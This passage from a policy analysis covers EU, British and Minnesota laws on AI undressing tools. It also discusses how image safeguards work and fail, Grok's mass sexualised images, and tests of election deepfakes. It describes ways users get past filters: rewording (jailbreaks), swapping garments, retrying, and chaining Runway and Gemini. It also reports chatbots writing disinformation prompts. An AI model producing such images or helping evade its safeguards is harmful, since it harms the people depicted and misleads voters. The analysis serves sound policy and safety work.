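Digital-rights groups, including Amnesty International and Access Now, accept that the harm is severe but object to the legislators' response. In *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position published by the EDRi network, they warn that the ban could affect consensual adult expression, sex workers, sexual-health information and security testing, and could encourage companies to filter too much. This is a strong objection, because a provider risks an enormous fine for letting through a forbidden picture but faces no penalty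 under Article 5 for refusing a lawful one.

EDRi and its partners also complain that the rule emphasises identifiable people and body parts, when the real issue for adults is consent. This is only half right about the text, since point (ba) includes lack of consent, but it better describes how companies are likely to apply the rule. A filter can recognise a breast but not consent, so many companies will probably comply by blocking all realistic nudity.

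The groups also do not want a provider to be liable merely because someone can *jailbreak* a general-purpose system by wording a request to get past its safeguards. The exclusion for "significant technical modification" gives little protection here, because wording a request does not modify the system, so the provider has to rely on having had adequate safeguards.

Finally, the groups object to the procedure. Article 112 of the AI Act already provided for a yearly review of the list of forbidden practices. Legislators instead put the new bans into a package meant to simplify the Act, without properly consulting the people affected. European companies can also still build and export systems that they may not sell at home.

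### The British offence

Since 29 June 2026 it has been a crime in Britain, under section 66I of the Sexual Offences Act 2003, to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a thing "for use as a generator of purported intimate images". Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which added the section, a "thing" can be a program, a service or information in electronic form. That is broad enough to cover both a website and a file of model weights. The solicitor Helen Holder explains that a purported intimate image is one that appears to be a photograph or film of an adult in an intimate state, so the offence does not cover faked audio on its own.

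The test is whether a reasonable person, "having regard to all the circumstances", would consider that the supplier made or provided the thing for that use, whatever the supplier privately intended. The circumstances might include the tool's name, sample pictures and advertising, and what the supplier knew about its customers. Calling an app a "fashion assistant" does little to help its owner if every example shows a woman's clothes being removed.

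The ministers Hanson and Levitt said that the offence covers every intimate image generator, consensual or not. Consent is not part of the offence, so a prosecutor need not prove that anyone made a picture, let alone made one without consent. Consent matters only if the supplier raises a defence, for which it must prove that it "took all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the tool to make such images without the consent of the person shown.

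The ministers' claim is therefore accurate about who can be charged but misleading about the possible outcome. A service that makes nude images only of adults who have proved their identity and consented is still a generator. Its owner can be charged, but should be acquitted if the court accepts that the checks were as good as they could reasonably be.

The British defence is worded more strictly than the European test, because it requires all reasonable steps rather than "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The British defence also puts the burden of proof on the supplier. In the EU, an authority would normally have to show that the safeguards were inadequate, since their inadequacy is part of what makes a general system illegal.

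The British offence has other defences too:

- Anyone may make or supply a generator in order to prevent, detect or investigate crime, or for criminal proceedings, anywhere in the world. The text does not limit this to the police, so a safety tester might be able to use it.
- Members of the intelligence services have a defence when carrying out their agency's functions.
- Staff of Ofcom, the communications regulator, and people assisting it have one for its online-safety work.

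Companies that only carry or temporarily store other people's data are exempt. A site that hosts users' files is also exempt if it did not know a file was a generator and promptly removed it on finding out. If a company commits the offence, any officer who consented to it or connived at it is also guilty. The maximum sentence is three years in prison, and an offender who receives at least 12 months may have to register with the police as a sex offender.

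The Home Office's police guidance, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), appeared on 15 October, three and a half months after the offence took effect. The Home Office addressed it to chief officers and described it as non-statutory. It can influence which cases the police pursue, but it cannot determine what a reasonable person would think of a general image editor.

### A narrower offence for child abuse images

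Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also has a separate offence for tools that generate child sexual abuse images, which was not in force in late July 2026. The offence covers making or adapting a thing to create such images, and possessing or supplying a thing "made or adapted" for that purpose.

Those words concern the tool's history. A person who retrains an image model on abuse material has adapted it, and anyone who knowingly keeps a copy commits the offence. A person who supplies an ordinary image model does not commit it merely because a customer could misuse the model. Section 66I is wider in this respect. If someone offers an unmodified, ordinary editor on a website that advertises undressing, a reasonable person would say that the website's owner was supplying it for that use, even though nobody built it for that.

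In other ways the child-abuse offence is harsher. It covers possession, carries up to five years in prison and has no defence of reasonable steps. A defendant does have a defence if he proves that he neither knew nor had cause to suspect what the tool was. Someone who received it unasked also has a defence to possession if he did not keep it for an unreasonable time. The harshness makes sense because a tool made to produce child-abuse images has no legitimate customers, and there is no consent for a supplier to check.

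The combination does not cover a general generator with poor filters, which may produce child abuse images even though nobody made or adapted it to do so. Baroness Kidron had complained about this gap. The EU's foreseeability test does cover such a generator, because paragraph 1a applies to child abuse material as well as to images of adults.

### Minnesota's ban in court

Minnesota went further than either. Its law, HF 1606, took effect on 1 August 2026 and bars website operators, software developers and others from letting users create realistic images of an identifiable person that show an intimate body part not shown in the original. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026), a Reuters report, calls it the first ban of its kind in the United States. The rule depends on the resulting picture, which led Reason to complain that it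 covers people who undress pictures of themselves.

The law passed the state Senate unanimously and lost only one vote in the House, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), a blog post based on local reporting. Victims can sue for damages. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, which tracks the case, gives the civil penalty as $500,000 for each violation.

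xAI sued on 27 July, arguing that the law breaches the First Amendment because it restricts speech according to its content and covers too much lawful speech. Judge Donovan Frank refused to block it. The company had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law, and he thought the delay suggested that it faced no immediate harm. In his ruling of 4 September he found "without hesitation" that the balance of equities favoured the state, as Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reported. He did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win on the constitutional question.

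On 2 October a federal appeals court put the law on hold while xAI appeals. Its one-sentence order gave no reasons, so lawmakers in other states cannot tell from it what they would have to change.

xAI told the court that its image generator has "rigorous protections" against sexualised images of real people, and it has begun suing users who get around them. Minnesota blames products like xAI's for a "staggering amount" of child sexual abuse material. Under the European test, this disagreement would be at the centre of the case, because good enough safeguards would make the tool legal. In Minnesota it matters less. A narrower law with a safeguards defence might survive the complaint that it covers too much, but xAI could still object that it singles out speech by content.

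### Four tools under two laws

No published judgment has applied the EU's rule or the British offence to a general image editor. The table applies their wording to four cases.

| Tool | EU rule | British offence |
|---|---|---|
| App advertised for undressing people | Illegal, because the advertising shows its intended purpose | An offence, unless the supplier proves it took all reasonable steps to prevent use without consent |
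| General editor with weak filters | Illegal if ordinary users can repeatedly get nude pictures of real people | Uncertain |
| The same editor with strong filters | Probably legal, if the provider also corrects failures | Probably no offence, with the defence in reserve |
| Open-weights model that a user alters | Depends on how much the user had to change and on who supplies the result | The user commits the offence by adapting it for this use; the original developer probably does not |

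The laws differ most on the image editor with weak filters. In the EU, a tester who uploads a clothed photograph and repeatedly gets a nude one has most of the evidence an authority needs. In Britain, a prosecutor must persuade the court that the company supplied the editor *for use as* a generator of intimate images. It helps the prosecutor that, as Baroness Levitt told the House of Lords, this need not be the tool's primary purpose. But expecting some customers to misuse a product is different from supplying it for that misuse. The US Supreme Court drew a similar line in *Grokster* when it said that the lack of a filter would not by itself make a company liable.

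If the company also sold a "spicy" mode, or kept its filters weak after months of complaints because undressing was bringing in subscribers, a reasonable person might well conclude that it was supplying the editor for that use. British law can therefore apply to a general product whose owner encourages or profits from abuse, but may not if the owner is merely careless.

The laws are harder to apply to open weights because several people are involved. In the EU, the developer that published the model can argue that users had to make a significant technical modification to produce the images. The argument is good if they had to retrain the model, but poor if they only had to delete a filter, as people did with Stable Diffusion. If the model makes the images without significant changes, the developer has the further problem that it cannot correct misuse of copies it no longer controls. It might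 reply that it published only a model, which the AI Act distinguishes from a complete AI system. A free licence is not a defence, because the Act does not exempt open-source systems from Article 5.

The AI Act does not apply to a user who alters the model at home for himself. It may not apply even if he uploads the altered version for others, because supplying a system counts only "in the course of a commercial activity", although the system itself can be free. In Britain, by contrast, adapting the model for this use is an offence even if he never shares it. The operator of a site that hosts his upload has to remove it promptly after learning what it is.

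Someone else may then offer the altered model through a website and charge for pictures. Both laws treat this person like the owner of the advertised app, even though another person did the technical work.

### Whether a bikini edit counts

Much of the argument over Grok concerned pictures that users had edited to show women in bikinis. The EU's ban in Article 5 refers to "intimate parts" without defining them. In ordinary English a bikini covers those parts, so an edit that replaces a woman's coat with a bikini is probably outside the ban, unless the fabric is transparent or the picture is sexually explicit in some other way.

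British law may give a different answer. The College of Policing's *Sharing photographs or film of people in an intimate state* first lists acts that a reasonable person would consider sexual. The Sexual Offences Act also includes exposed genitals, buttocks and breasts, and counts them as exposed if they are covered only by underwear or by something that covers about the same area. A bikini covers roughly that area, so a prosecutor could argue that the edit is intimate. The defence would reply that Parliament can't have meant to include what people wear at swimming pools.

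If the man asks for a beach picture with his colleague and the editor puts her in a bikini, the picture could therefore be legal in the EU but illegal in London. The safest course for a provider is to refuse swimwear edits of real people everywhere, which would also stop people from virtually trying on a swimsuit before buying it. If the Commission reads "intimate parts" narrowly, though, the ban will not cover many of the Grok pictures that made it urgent.

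### Who will enforce the ban

In the EU, national authorities and the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, handle enforcement. The Commission says people can complain to them or go directly to court. Its complaint tool covers only systems within the AI Office's remit, so a victim may first have to work out which authority is responsible, and she may not know which tool made the picture.

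The AI Act applies to foreign providers that offer their systems in the Union. Its formal reach is wider than that of the British offence, which covers conduct abroad only by British nationals and companies, and by UK residents if the conduct is also a crime in the country where it takes place. But an authority still has to identify the owner of an anonymous website and collect the fine. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the harm occurs on small sites, often offshore, while the EU's strongest platform duties apply only to the largest services.

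An audit of 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament found that 50 members were depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. Of these, 46 were women, about one in six of the women in the Parliament. Eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online, while some of the others were associated only through leftover search results. The audit came out in October, before the ban applied, so it is a baseline for judging the ban later.

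Twenty-two members appeared on what Shultz and colleagues call gateway sites, which put a link to an undressing app next to a named politician's biography or portrait. These sites generate nothing themselves, so they are probably not AI systems under Article 5. Shultz and colleagues want the EU to extend the rules to these sites and to the misuse of open-weights models. British prosecutors may already be able to argue that their law covers gateway sites, because its definition of a generator includes a service for "facilitating" the creation of the images.

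The same brief recommends due-diligence duties for app stores, payment providers, web hosts and domain registrars, which are easier to find than the people who run the apps. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission used a different law, the Digital Services Act, to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they keep undressing apps from reaching users. These were requests for information, and the Commission had not accused any of the four of breaking the law.

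## Whether safeguards can tell abuse from play

Under both the EU's ban and the British defence, a supplier's legal position depends partly on how good its safeguards are. Some safeguards fail because the provider leaves out an obvious check, or adds it to its website but forgets its app. Others would fail despite the provider's best efforts, because it has no way to learn the fact that distinguishes abuse from play. A regulator can reasonably fine a provider for leaving out a check, but fines cannot fix a safeguard that depends on information the provider does not have.

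### What each gate goes by

The simplest prompt filter is a list of banned terms, which users can evade with synonyms. A language model that judges the meaning of the whole request does better. Checks on uploaded pictures can estimate whether a photograph shows a real person, whether that person looks like a child, and whether the file matches a known abuse image.

An output classifier is a program that developers train on pictures labelled as allowed or forbidden. It gives each finished picture a score, and the provider blocks everything above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more abuse but also blocks more innocent pictures. A threshold could avoid both errors only if every abusive picture scored higher than every innocent one, but the scores of abusive and innocent swimwear pictures overlap.

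The remaining safeguards depend on who the user is, where they are, what they have done before, or what the person in the picture wants.

| Gate | Information it uses | What it can stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt filter | The words of the request | Open requests to undress someone | Abuse in innocent wording |
| Upload check | The photographs supplied | Edits of children and of famous faces | Adults whom no list includes |
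| Output classifier | The finished picture | Nudity, however the user asked for it | Harm that is not visible |
| Account identity | A name, age or document | Anonymous use, and the return of banned users | A first offence under a real name |
| Payment | A card or subscription | Casual use by people who won't pay | Abusers who will |
| Location | The apparent place of the internet connection | Use in a country that forbids it | Users elsewhere, or who route their connection through another country |
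| Verified consent | An answer from the person depicted | Pictures that person refuses | Later misuse of a picture she agreed to |
| Monitoring after use | Many requests from one account, and complaints | Repeated abuse | The first picture |

Famous people get some extra protection because a provider can list their names and faces, but these lists don't cover private people such as the colleague in the beach picture. Companies also differ in how they use the lists. The Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, asked six image and video generators to show 15 politicians, technology executives and other well-known people at a protest. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Cuomo deepfaked himself you can too*, the platforms had "a patchwork of restrictions".

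### What a good filter does to ten million edits

Suppose people make 10 million edits a day with an image editor, and 0.5% of them, or 50,000, are abusive. A filter that catches 95% of the abusive edits and wrongly blocks 2% of the harmless ones would stop 47,500 abusive edits and miss 2,500. It would also block 199,000 of the 9.95 million harmless edits.

The filter blocks 246,500 edits a day, and fewer than one in five of them is abusive. Harmless edits outnumber abusive ones by 199 to 1, so even a small error rate on harmless edits produces most of the blocks. A provider that treated every blocked user as an abuser would usually be wrong.

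Human reviewers could correct the mistakes, but they would have to look at other people's private photographs. If each blocked edit took 30 seconds to check, reviewing the day's blocked edits would take more than 2,000 hours, or about 257 people working eight-hour shifts.

Raising the filter's catch rate to 99% would stop another 2,000 abusive edits but still block 199,000 harmless ones. Cutting the rate of wrongful blocks from 2% to 0.1% would reduce the number of blocked harmless edits to 9,950, and about 83% of all blocks would then be correct. A low rate of wrongful blocks is realistic for undressing, because few people making birthday cards ask for anything that resembles a nude.

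The figure of 2,500 missed edits is also less reliable than it looks, because a blocked user can try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, someone who tried 14 times would be more likely than not to succeed. Real attempts aren't independent, though, because some wordings work every time and others never do.

Monitoring is useful against this kind of persistence. Suppose the provider suspends any account with at least three blocks in ten edits. Someone making ten harmless edits, each with a 2% chance of a wrongful block, would be suspended less than once in a thousand times, while someone making ten abusive edits would almost certainly be suspended. The rule would be unfair to a swimwear designer, whose wrongful blocks would come in clusters, but a pattern across ten requests is much better evidence than a single request. The rule would also miss an abuser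 who gets the picture he wants on the first attempt, because one request doesn't form a pattern.

### Two identical requests

The 95% figure also holds only if abuse leaves some sign. Suppose that 10,000 of the 50,000 abusive edits resemble the beach picture and are abusive only because the woman did not consent. The filter would block these at the same 2% rate as harmless edits. It would stop 200 of them and 38,000 of the other 40,000, for an overall catch rate of about 76%. A provider that tested the filter only on requests for nudity would not detect this shortfall.

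More training would not fix this, because a filter can use only what the provider has when a request arrives, including the words, the photographs and the account's history. None of that records what the woman wants. If that information is the same for her husband and the colleague she rejected, the filter is equally likely to block either request.

The information a safeguard sees is seldom exactly the same for two users. An account used to place its owner on a beach with 40 different women looks different from one that has used the same face for three years. Collecting more account history therefore helps, but it also means more surveillance of everyone, and it can't distinguish a husband from a rejected colleague when both have clean accounts.

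Asking the person depicted can tell a provider whether they consent, which a filter can't determine from the request. Suppose a provider receives 10,000 requests to put the user in a picture with another adult, 100 of them lack that adult's consent, and nothing else distinguishes those 100 from the rest. A filter that blocked 10% of all requests would stop 10 of the 100 abusive ones and lose 990 harmless pictures. If the provider instead asked each person depicted, and 10% of the willing people never answered, it would also lose 990 harmless pictures. If abusers managed to fake 5% of the answers they needed, the provider would still stop 95 of the 100 abusive requests, compared with 10 for the filter.

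The check has drawbacks that the numbers don't measure. To know whom to ask, the provider must match the face in an uploaded photograph to a person it can contact, most obviously by using a database of faces. A woman who wanted protection from strangers might have to give a picture of her face to every company that makes an image editor. The check can also fail if a violent partner forces someone to press "yes".

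### Products that ask the person depicted

Sora's cameo feature was the best-known attempt at verified consent in a video product. It required a person to record a short video with sound, so someone else's photograph was not enough. Soon after the 2025 launch, Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection, said it had got past the check with imitations of well-known people. The company had a product to promote, but its claim is plausible because such a check has to distinguish a live speaker from a good deepfake.

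Dead people cannot record their consent, and OpenAI at first let users depict historical figures without permission, so heirs could object only after noticing the videos. In October 2025, OpenAI paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate objected to disrespectful ones.

OpenAI later accepted users' word that other people had consented. It closed the app in April 2026 to save computing power, so the closure is not evidence that asking for consent failed.

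Providers of voice-cloning tools can verify a speaker by asking them to read a sentence the provider has just made up, then checking that the words are right and the voice matches the sample. A fraudster who only has a clip from somebody's wedding video can't supply a recording of that sentence in the right voice, unless he makes it with another voice-cloning tool.

Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, examined six voice-cloning products in March 2025 and found that four had no technical means of confirming the speaker's consent. Users only had to tick a box or make a similar declaration. The other two, Descript and Resemble AI, had taken steps to make cloning without consent harder. The products may have changed since, but the result shows that leaving out consent checks was often a business decision, since competitors already had them.

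### Grok and the missing filter

Grok is a different case because a provider can recognise the worst kind of picture it produced. In late December 2025, users of X began asking the chatbot's public account to undress women and children in photographs. They could type something like "put her in underwear", and the account would post the result on X. On 31 December Elon Musk, who controls X and xAI, shared a generated picture of himself in a bikini, and interest then rose sharply. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that by 3 January a post from Grok's account had admitted "lapses in safeguards".

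The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, estimated the scale separately. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) describes both methods. The Times got its totals from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January. The reporters ran 525,000 of these through two AI models, one to find women and the other to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of the 4.4 million, or 1.8 million, were probably sexualised images of women.

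CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok made over 11 days. An AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of the sample as sexualised, which scales up to about three million. It also found 101 sexualised images of children, which scales up to about 23,000. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the counts.

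Because the sample is so large, the usual margin of error on the three million figure is only about 30,000 images either way. Chance matters more for the estimate of images of children, which rests on a count of only 101, and the same calculation gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The three million figure depends more on definitions than on chance, since CCDH counted men and children as well as women, and included ordinary swimwear.

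CCDH also did not look at the prompts, so, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out, its estimate of three million mixes altered photographs of real people with pictures made from text alone. The number of sexualised images made without somebody's consent must be lower. But both estimates cover only what Grok posted on X, and people could also make pictures privately in Grok's own app.

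Other counts support this. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that AI Forensics, a non-profit in Paris, analysed more than 20,000 images and found people in "minimal attire" in over half of them, with 2% appearing to be minors. The figure of 6,700 images an hour came from the researcher Genevieve Oh. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* gives 6,700 as the total for a whole day, but the hourly figure must be right, because the Times's 1.8 million works out at more than 8,000 an hour. Oh found that the five other leading sites for sexualised deepfakes averaged 79 new undressing images an hour.

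### Charging for access

On 9 January Grok's account announced that only paying subscribers could generate and edit images. (Conger and colleagues date the limit to 8 January.) The limit cut off most users and so significantly reduced the number of images. xAI later said that payment would help it hold abusers accountable.

Nolan (2026), in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*, reported several objections to limiting the tool to paying users. Henry Ajder, who studies deepfakes, said that people can easily give false details and use temporary payment methods, and that a payment record helps only after somebody has made the picture. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, found users turning her photographs into explicit images and said that many of the accounts targeting her were already verified. The British prime minister's spokesperson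 complained that X had turned making unlawful images into "a premium service".

A payment gate filters people by how much they want the picture. It would remove many casual imitators, who probably accounted for much of the January surge, but a man obsessed with one woman is among the most likely to pay $8.

The limit also applied to only some of the ways to use the tool. On 15 January the Associated Press found that free users could still edit pictures with the "Edit image" button on X, and on Grok's website and app (Kurtenbach, 2026, *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*).

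### Blocking the edits and the places

On 14 January X announced two further measures. Grok's account on X would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis, for all users, including paying ones. Where the law forbids such images, X would also "geoblock" their generation, through that account and in the Grok built into X.

The edit block targeted the abuse directly and had some effect. Conger and colleagues found that Grok afterwards largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. When a filter refuses one kind of garment, users can ask for another, and the provider eventually has to decide whether a tight dress is too revealing.

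Geoblocking restricts a tool only where the law bans its output. It can keep a company out of legal trouble in a country with a ban, but it doesn't protect a woman there if someone in a country without one alters her picture. The altered picture still appears on the same global site. The company also has to judge correctly where the pictures are illegal. Kurtenbach reported that the day after the announcement, the tool still produced images of people in bikinis on a free account in California, whose attorney general had just opened an investigation.

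Neither measure covered Grok's separate app and website. According to a Futurism timeline, reporters at Wired, Bellingcat and The Verge found on 15 January that both still made photorealistic nudes of real people, including in Britain. Malwarebytes reported on 4 February that nine Reuters reporters then tried dozens of prompts and still obtained sexualised images (*Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes*, 2026).

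Removal of the images was also incomplete. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X. Engadget adds that images remained available at their direct web addresses even after X had removed the posts.

The provider could have recognised much of this abuse, but either didn't or did so in only one place. Checking finished pictures for nudity on every route to the tool would have stopped the nudes without any information about consent. Stopping the bikini pictures required a broader rule against revealing edits of real people. X adopted that rule after two weeks of abuse, but applied it only to its own site.

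### Governments and courts

Rather than wait for xAI's filters, Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia the next day, and the Philippines said it was preparing to do the same. A national block is the least selective kind of location-based restriction, because it takes the chatbot away from everyone in the country, including people who only want harmless things such as help with homework.

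The European Commission ordered X on 8 January to keep its internal documents about Grok. Ofcom opened its investigation four days later. India, France and Brazil also demanded action or began inquiries.

Ofcom's case shows that the law can have the same gap as the safeguards. Ofcom is investigating X under the Online Safety Act, which gives it limited power over images that standalone chatbots create. It therefore left xAI out and asked whether X had assessed and reduced the risk of sexual deepfakes spreading on its network, according to MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* (2026). Ofcom's researchers tested X and its version of Grok in February and March, using accounts and devices that Ofcom managed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*.

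In June, a Wired investigation found that Grok was still hosting explicit deepfakes of famous women, made without their consent. xAI removed the links the reporters had found, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). Some of the pictures could predate the new limits, so hosting them is a different failure from generating them. But a provider can search the pictures it keeps on its own servers, and in this case the reporters found them before xAI did.

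Masnick and Bode, who write for Techdirt, report that police arrested several people for using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, in some cases after X reported them to the American clearing house for reports of such material. Supporters of hosted access would hope for this kind of monitoring, though the reports came after the images existed. By July many people were suing xAI over pictures Grok had made, and xAI was suing one of its users. St. Clair had sued in January, and xAI countersued, saying she had broken its terms of service.

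The British case was still open in the autumn. On 14 October Ofcom narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content and on complaints and reporting, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. Ofcom says that if it thinks X broke the law, it must issue a provisional decision and let the company respond before making a final decision. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Nine months after the abuse peaked, Ofcom had not fined X for it, which weakens the argument that the threat of a fine makes providers act early.

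### Six image generators tested twice

Grok was an extreme case. In 2026, the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested a wider range of companies on fake election pictures, which raise the same difficulty as pictures of people. A photorealistic image of someone putting ballots into a drop box could illustrate a leaflet on how to vote or support a lie about fraud.

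The researchers posed as people sympathetic to election conspiracy theories and questioned six chatbots, all of which disputed the false claims even under pressure. They then asked chatbots to write 100 prompts for making false evidence of fraud, and most refused. Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center said in an interview in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026) that Grok wrote the prompts and replied that election disinformation was not on its list of disallowed activities.

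In the spring test, the researchers gave these prompts to six image generators, and all six produced fake election material, including an image of a person stuffing ballots into a drop box and an official-looking federal memo about millions of ineligible voters. Norden said that every tool made "at least a decent number" of deceptive items. His description is too vague to rank the companies, but the results show that a chatbot's refusal to repeat a lie in text is weak evidence that an image tool will refuse to illustrate it.

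The Brennan Center ran its image prompts again in October. Ahmed and Doyle (2026) found real safety improvements at only one of the six companies in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*. EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026) reports that two others had made convincing fakes easier to produce and the remaining three had changed little.

OpenAI was the company that improved. In the spring, one version of ChatGPT would make a fake Homeland Security memo only with a mark saying it was fictional, but a faster version removed the mark on request. Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that by October the faster version drew the memo as a cartoon and the slower one refused outright. A cartoon is a clever compromise for this kind of picture, because an illustrator still gets something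 usable while a fraudster loses the realism he needs. It would give less protection to a woman someone wants to humiliate, since a recognisable nude cartoon can humiliate her too.

Meta AI got worse on at least one prompt. In April it refused to make a fake executive order restricting mail voting, but it later made one, with some garbled text. A single prompt is weak evidence, because image generators can answer the same request differently on different days. Google's Gemini made more realistic pictures than before and had dropped its visible watermark, though an invisible one remained.

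Improvement on one subject may not carry over to another. NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026), published in late October, reported that OpenAI's new image generator produced pictures spreading false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of cases. The Brennan Center got its cartoons from prompts about election fraud, so the two findings don't conflict. The two groups may also have tested different versions. More generally, researchers were still getting forbidden images from leading models in October 2026.

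Labels on generated pictures did not help much either. When the Brennan Center gave the fakes back to the chatbots and asked whether they were authentic, most chatbots got it wrong, even with pictures they had generated themselves. A California law that took effect in August requires companies to add data showing where a generated image came from, but Norden explained that one company's marks need not be readable by another's tool. The chatbots still failed a follow-up test after the law took effect. A victim who uploads a fake nude to a chatbot is therefore unlikely to establish that it is fake, let alone whose tool made it.

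In the tests, some safeguards also changed a request instead of refusing it. When the researchers asked Runway, a video and image generator, for a scene of someone tampering with mail ballots, it made the scene with ordinary mail instead. They then uploaded the result to Gemini and asked it to replace the mail with ballots, which it did.

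## Whether holding a model back reduces abuse

Since even carefully built filters miss some abuse, a developer may prefer to hold back a new model until it knows more about the risks. OpenAI tried this in 2019 with GPT-2, which could continue a passage of text for several coherent paragraphs. GPT-2 was much weaker than today's models and could not generate images, but OpenAI recorded in unusual detail what it did during the delay and what it found.

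OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and published only the smallest of its four versions. The company feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in emails and automate abusive posts, according to its report on the release, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). Larger versions produced better text, so OpenAI released the four in order of size. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from the three larger versions.

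| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | No score reported |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

Cornell was one of four partners that studied GPT-2 under agreements with OpenAI. The others were the University of Oregon, which looked for biases, the University of Texas at Austin, which worked on detecting the model's text, and a centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies. In an earlier Cornell test, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples.

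The last increase in model size raised the credibility score by only 0.19 points, compared with 0.65 for the increase before it. OpenAI said this made it more inclined to publish the largest version, so in this respect the staged release worked as intended.

Other findings were less reassuring. The Middlebury researchers retrained GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and it produced propaganda for each ideology. OpenAI's best detector recognised text from the largest version about 95% of the time, but the company had said in August that a useful detector would probably need 99.9% or more. If one article in 100 on a website were machine-written, a detector that was right 95% of the time would wrongly flag about five human articles for every machine-written one it caught.

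OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2 anyway, partly because it had found so little misuse. Its staff watched public forums where people organise disinformation and harassment. They found no working tools for abuse and only some talk of misusing GPT-2, mostly from people with little technical skill, which had declined by mid-May. They could not see what skilled criminals or intelligence services were doing, and they knew that several governments had experimented with language models.

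### Rehearsal or needless alarm

By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Two master's students at Brown University, who had never worked on language models, trained their own version of the largest model with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues report in *OpenGPT-2* that it predicted text about as well as the original on most tests. They published its weights that August, before OpenAI published those of the original.

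Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, announced in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he would publish his copy of GPT-2 on 1 July unless someone convinced him not to. He changed his mind after talking to other researchers. He later reported in *Addendum* that his copy was much worse than GPT-2, so not every replication was a real substitute.

The Brown copy provides a rough test of whether the delay reduced abuse. Anyone could download it from August, and in November OpenAI still reported no strong evidence of misuse, so withholding the largest version for those last months probably prevented very little. The first six months are harder to judge because no equally good copy was public, but people could already download the smaller versions, and OpenAI found no misuse of those either.

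People who approved of the delay mostly valued it as practice. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, to which OpenAI belonged, called it a useful experiment, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said AI researchers would need historical examples of how to handle dangerous work and had to create some. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the delay achieved little because the model was so easy to copy, but that it might set a precedent.

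Critics thought OpenAI had caused needless alarm. It had given a few journalists access to the full model before publishing the research, and EFF complained about the resulting headlines, including "Brace for the robot apocalypse". OpenAI's own monitoring supports this complaint, since the company attributed early talk of misuse to media attention. A dramatic announcement can also help rivals. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) argues that the hard part of developing a technology is usually showing that a problem can be solved, and OpenAI had shown that in February.

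Vanya Cohen, one of the Brown students, said that withholding GPT-2 did more to slow work on countermeasures than to stop replication, because language models were the best tools for detecting their own text. OpenAI's results weaken this argument. OpenAI built its best detector from a different kind of model, which could not write fluent text, and trained it on samples of GPT-2's output. It had published such samples in May, so defenders could do much of this work without the weights.

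GPT-2's delayed release had some influence at first. The Allen Institute for AI released its own text generator, Grover, in stages. But Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, examined the technical reports for ten popular open-weights video generators and found no mention of staged release in any of them. Developers of the tools that people now use to make fake sexual videos mostly did not follow GPT-2's precedent.

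### DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion

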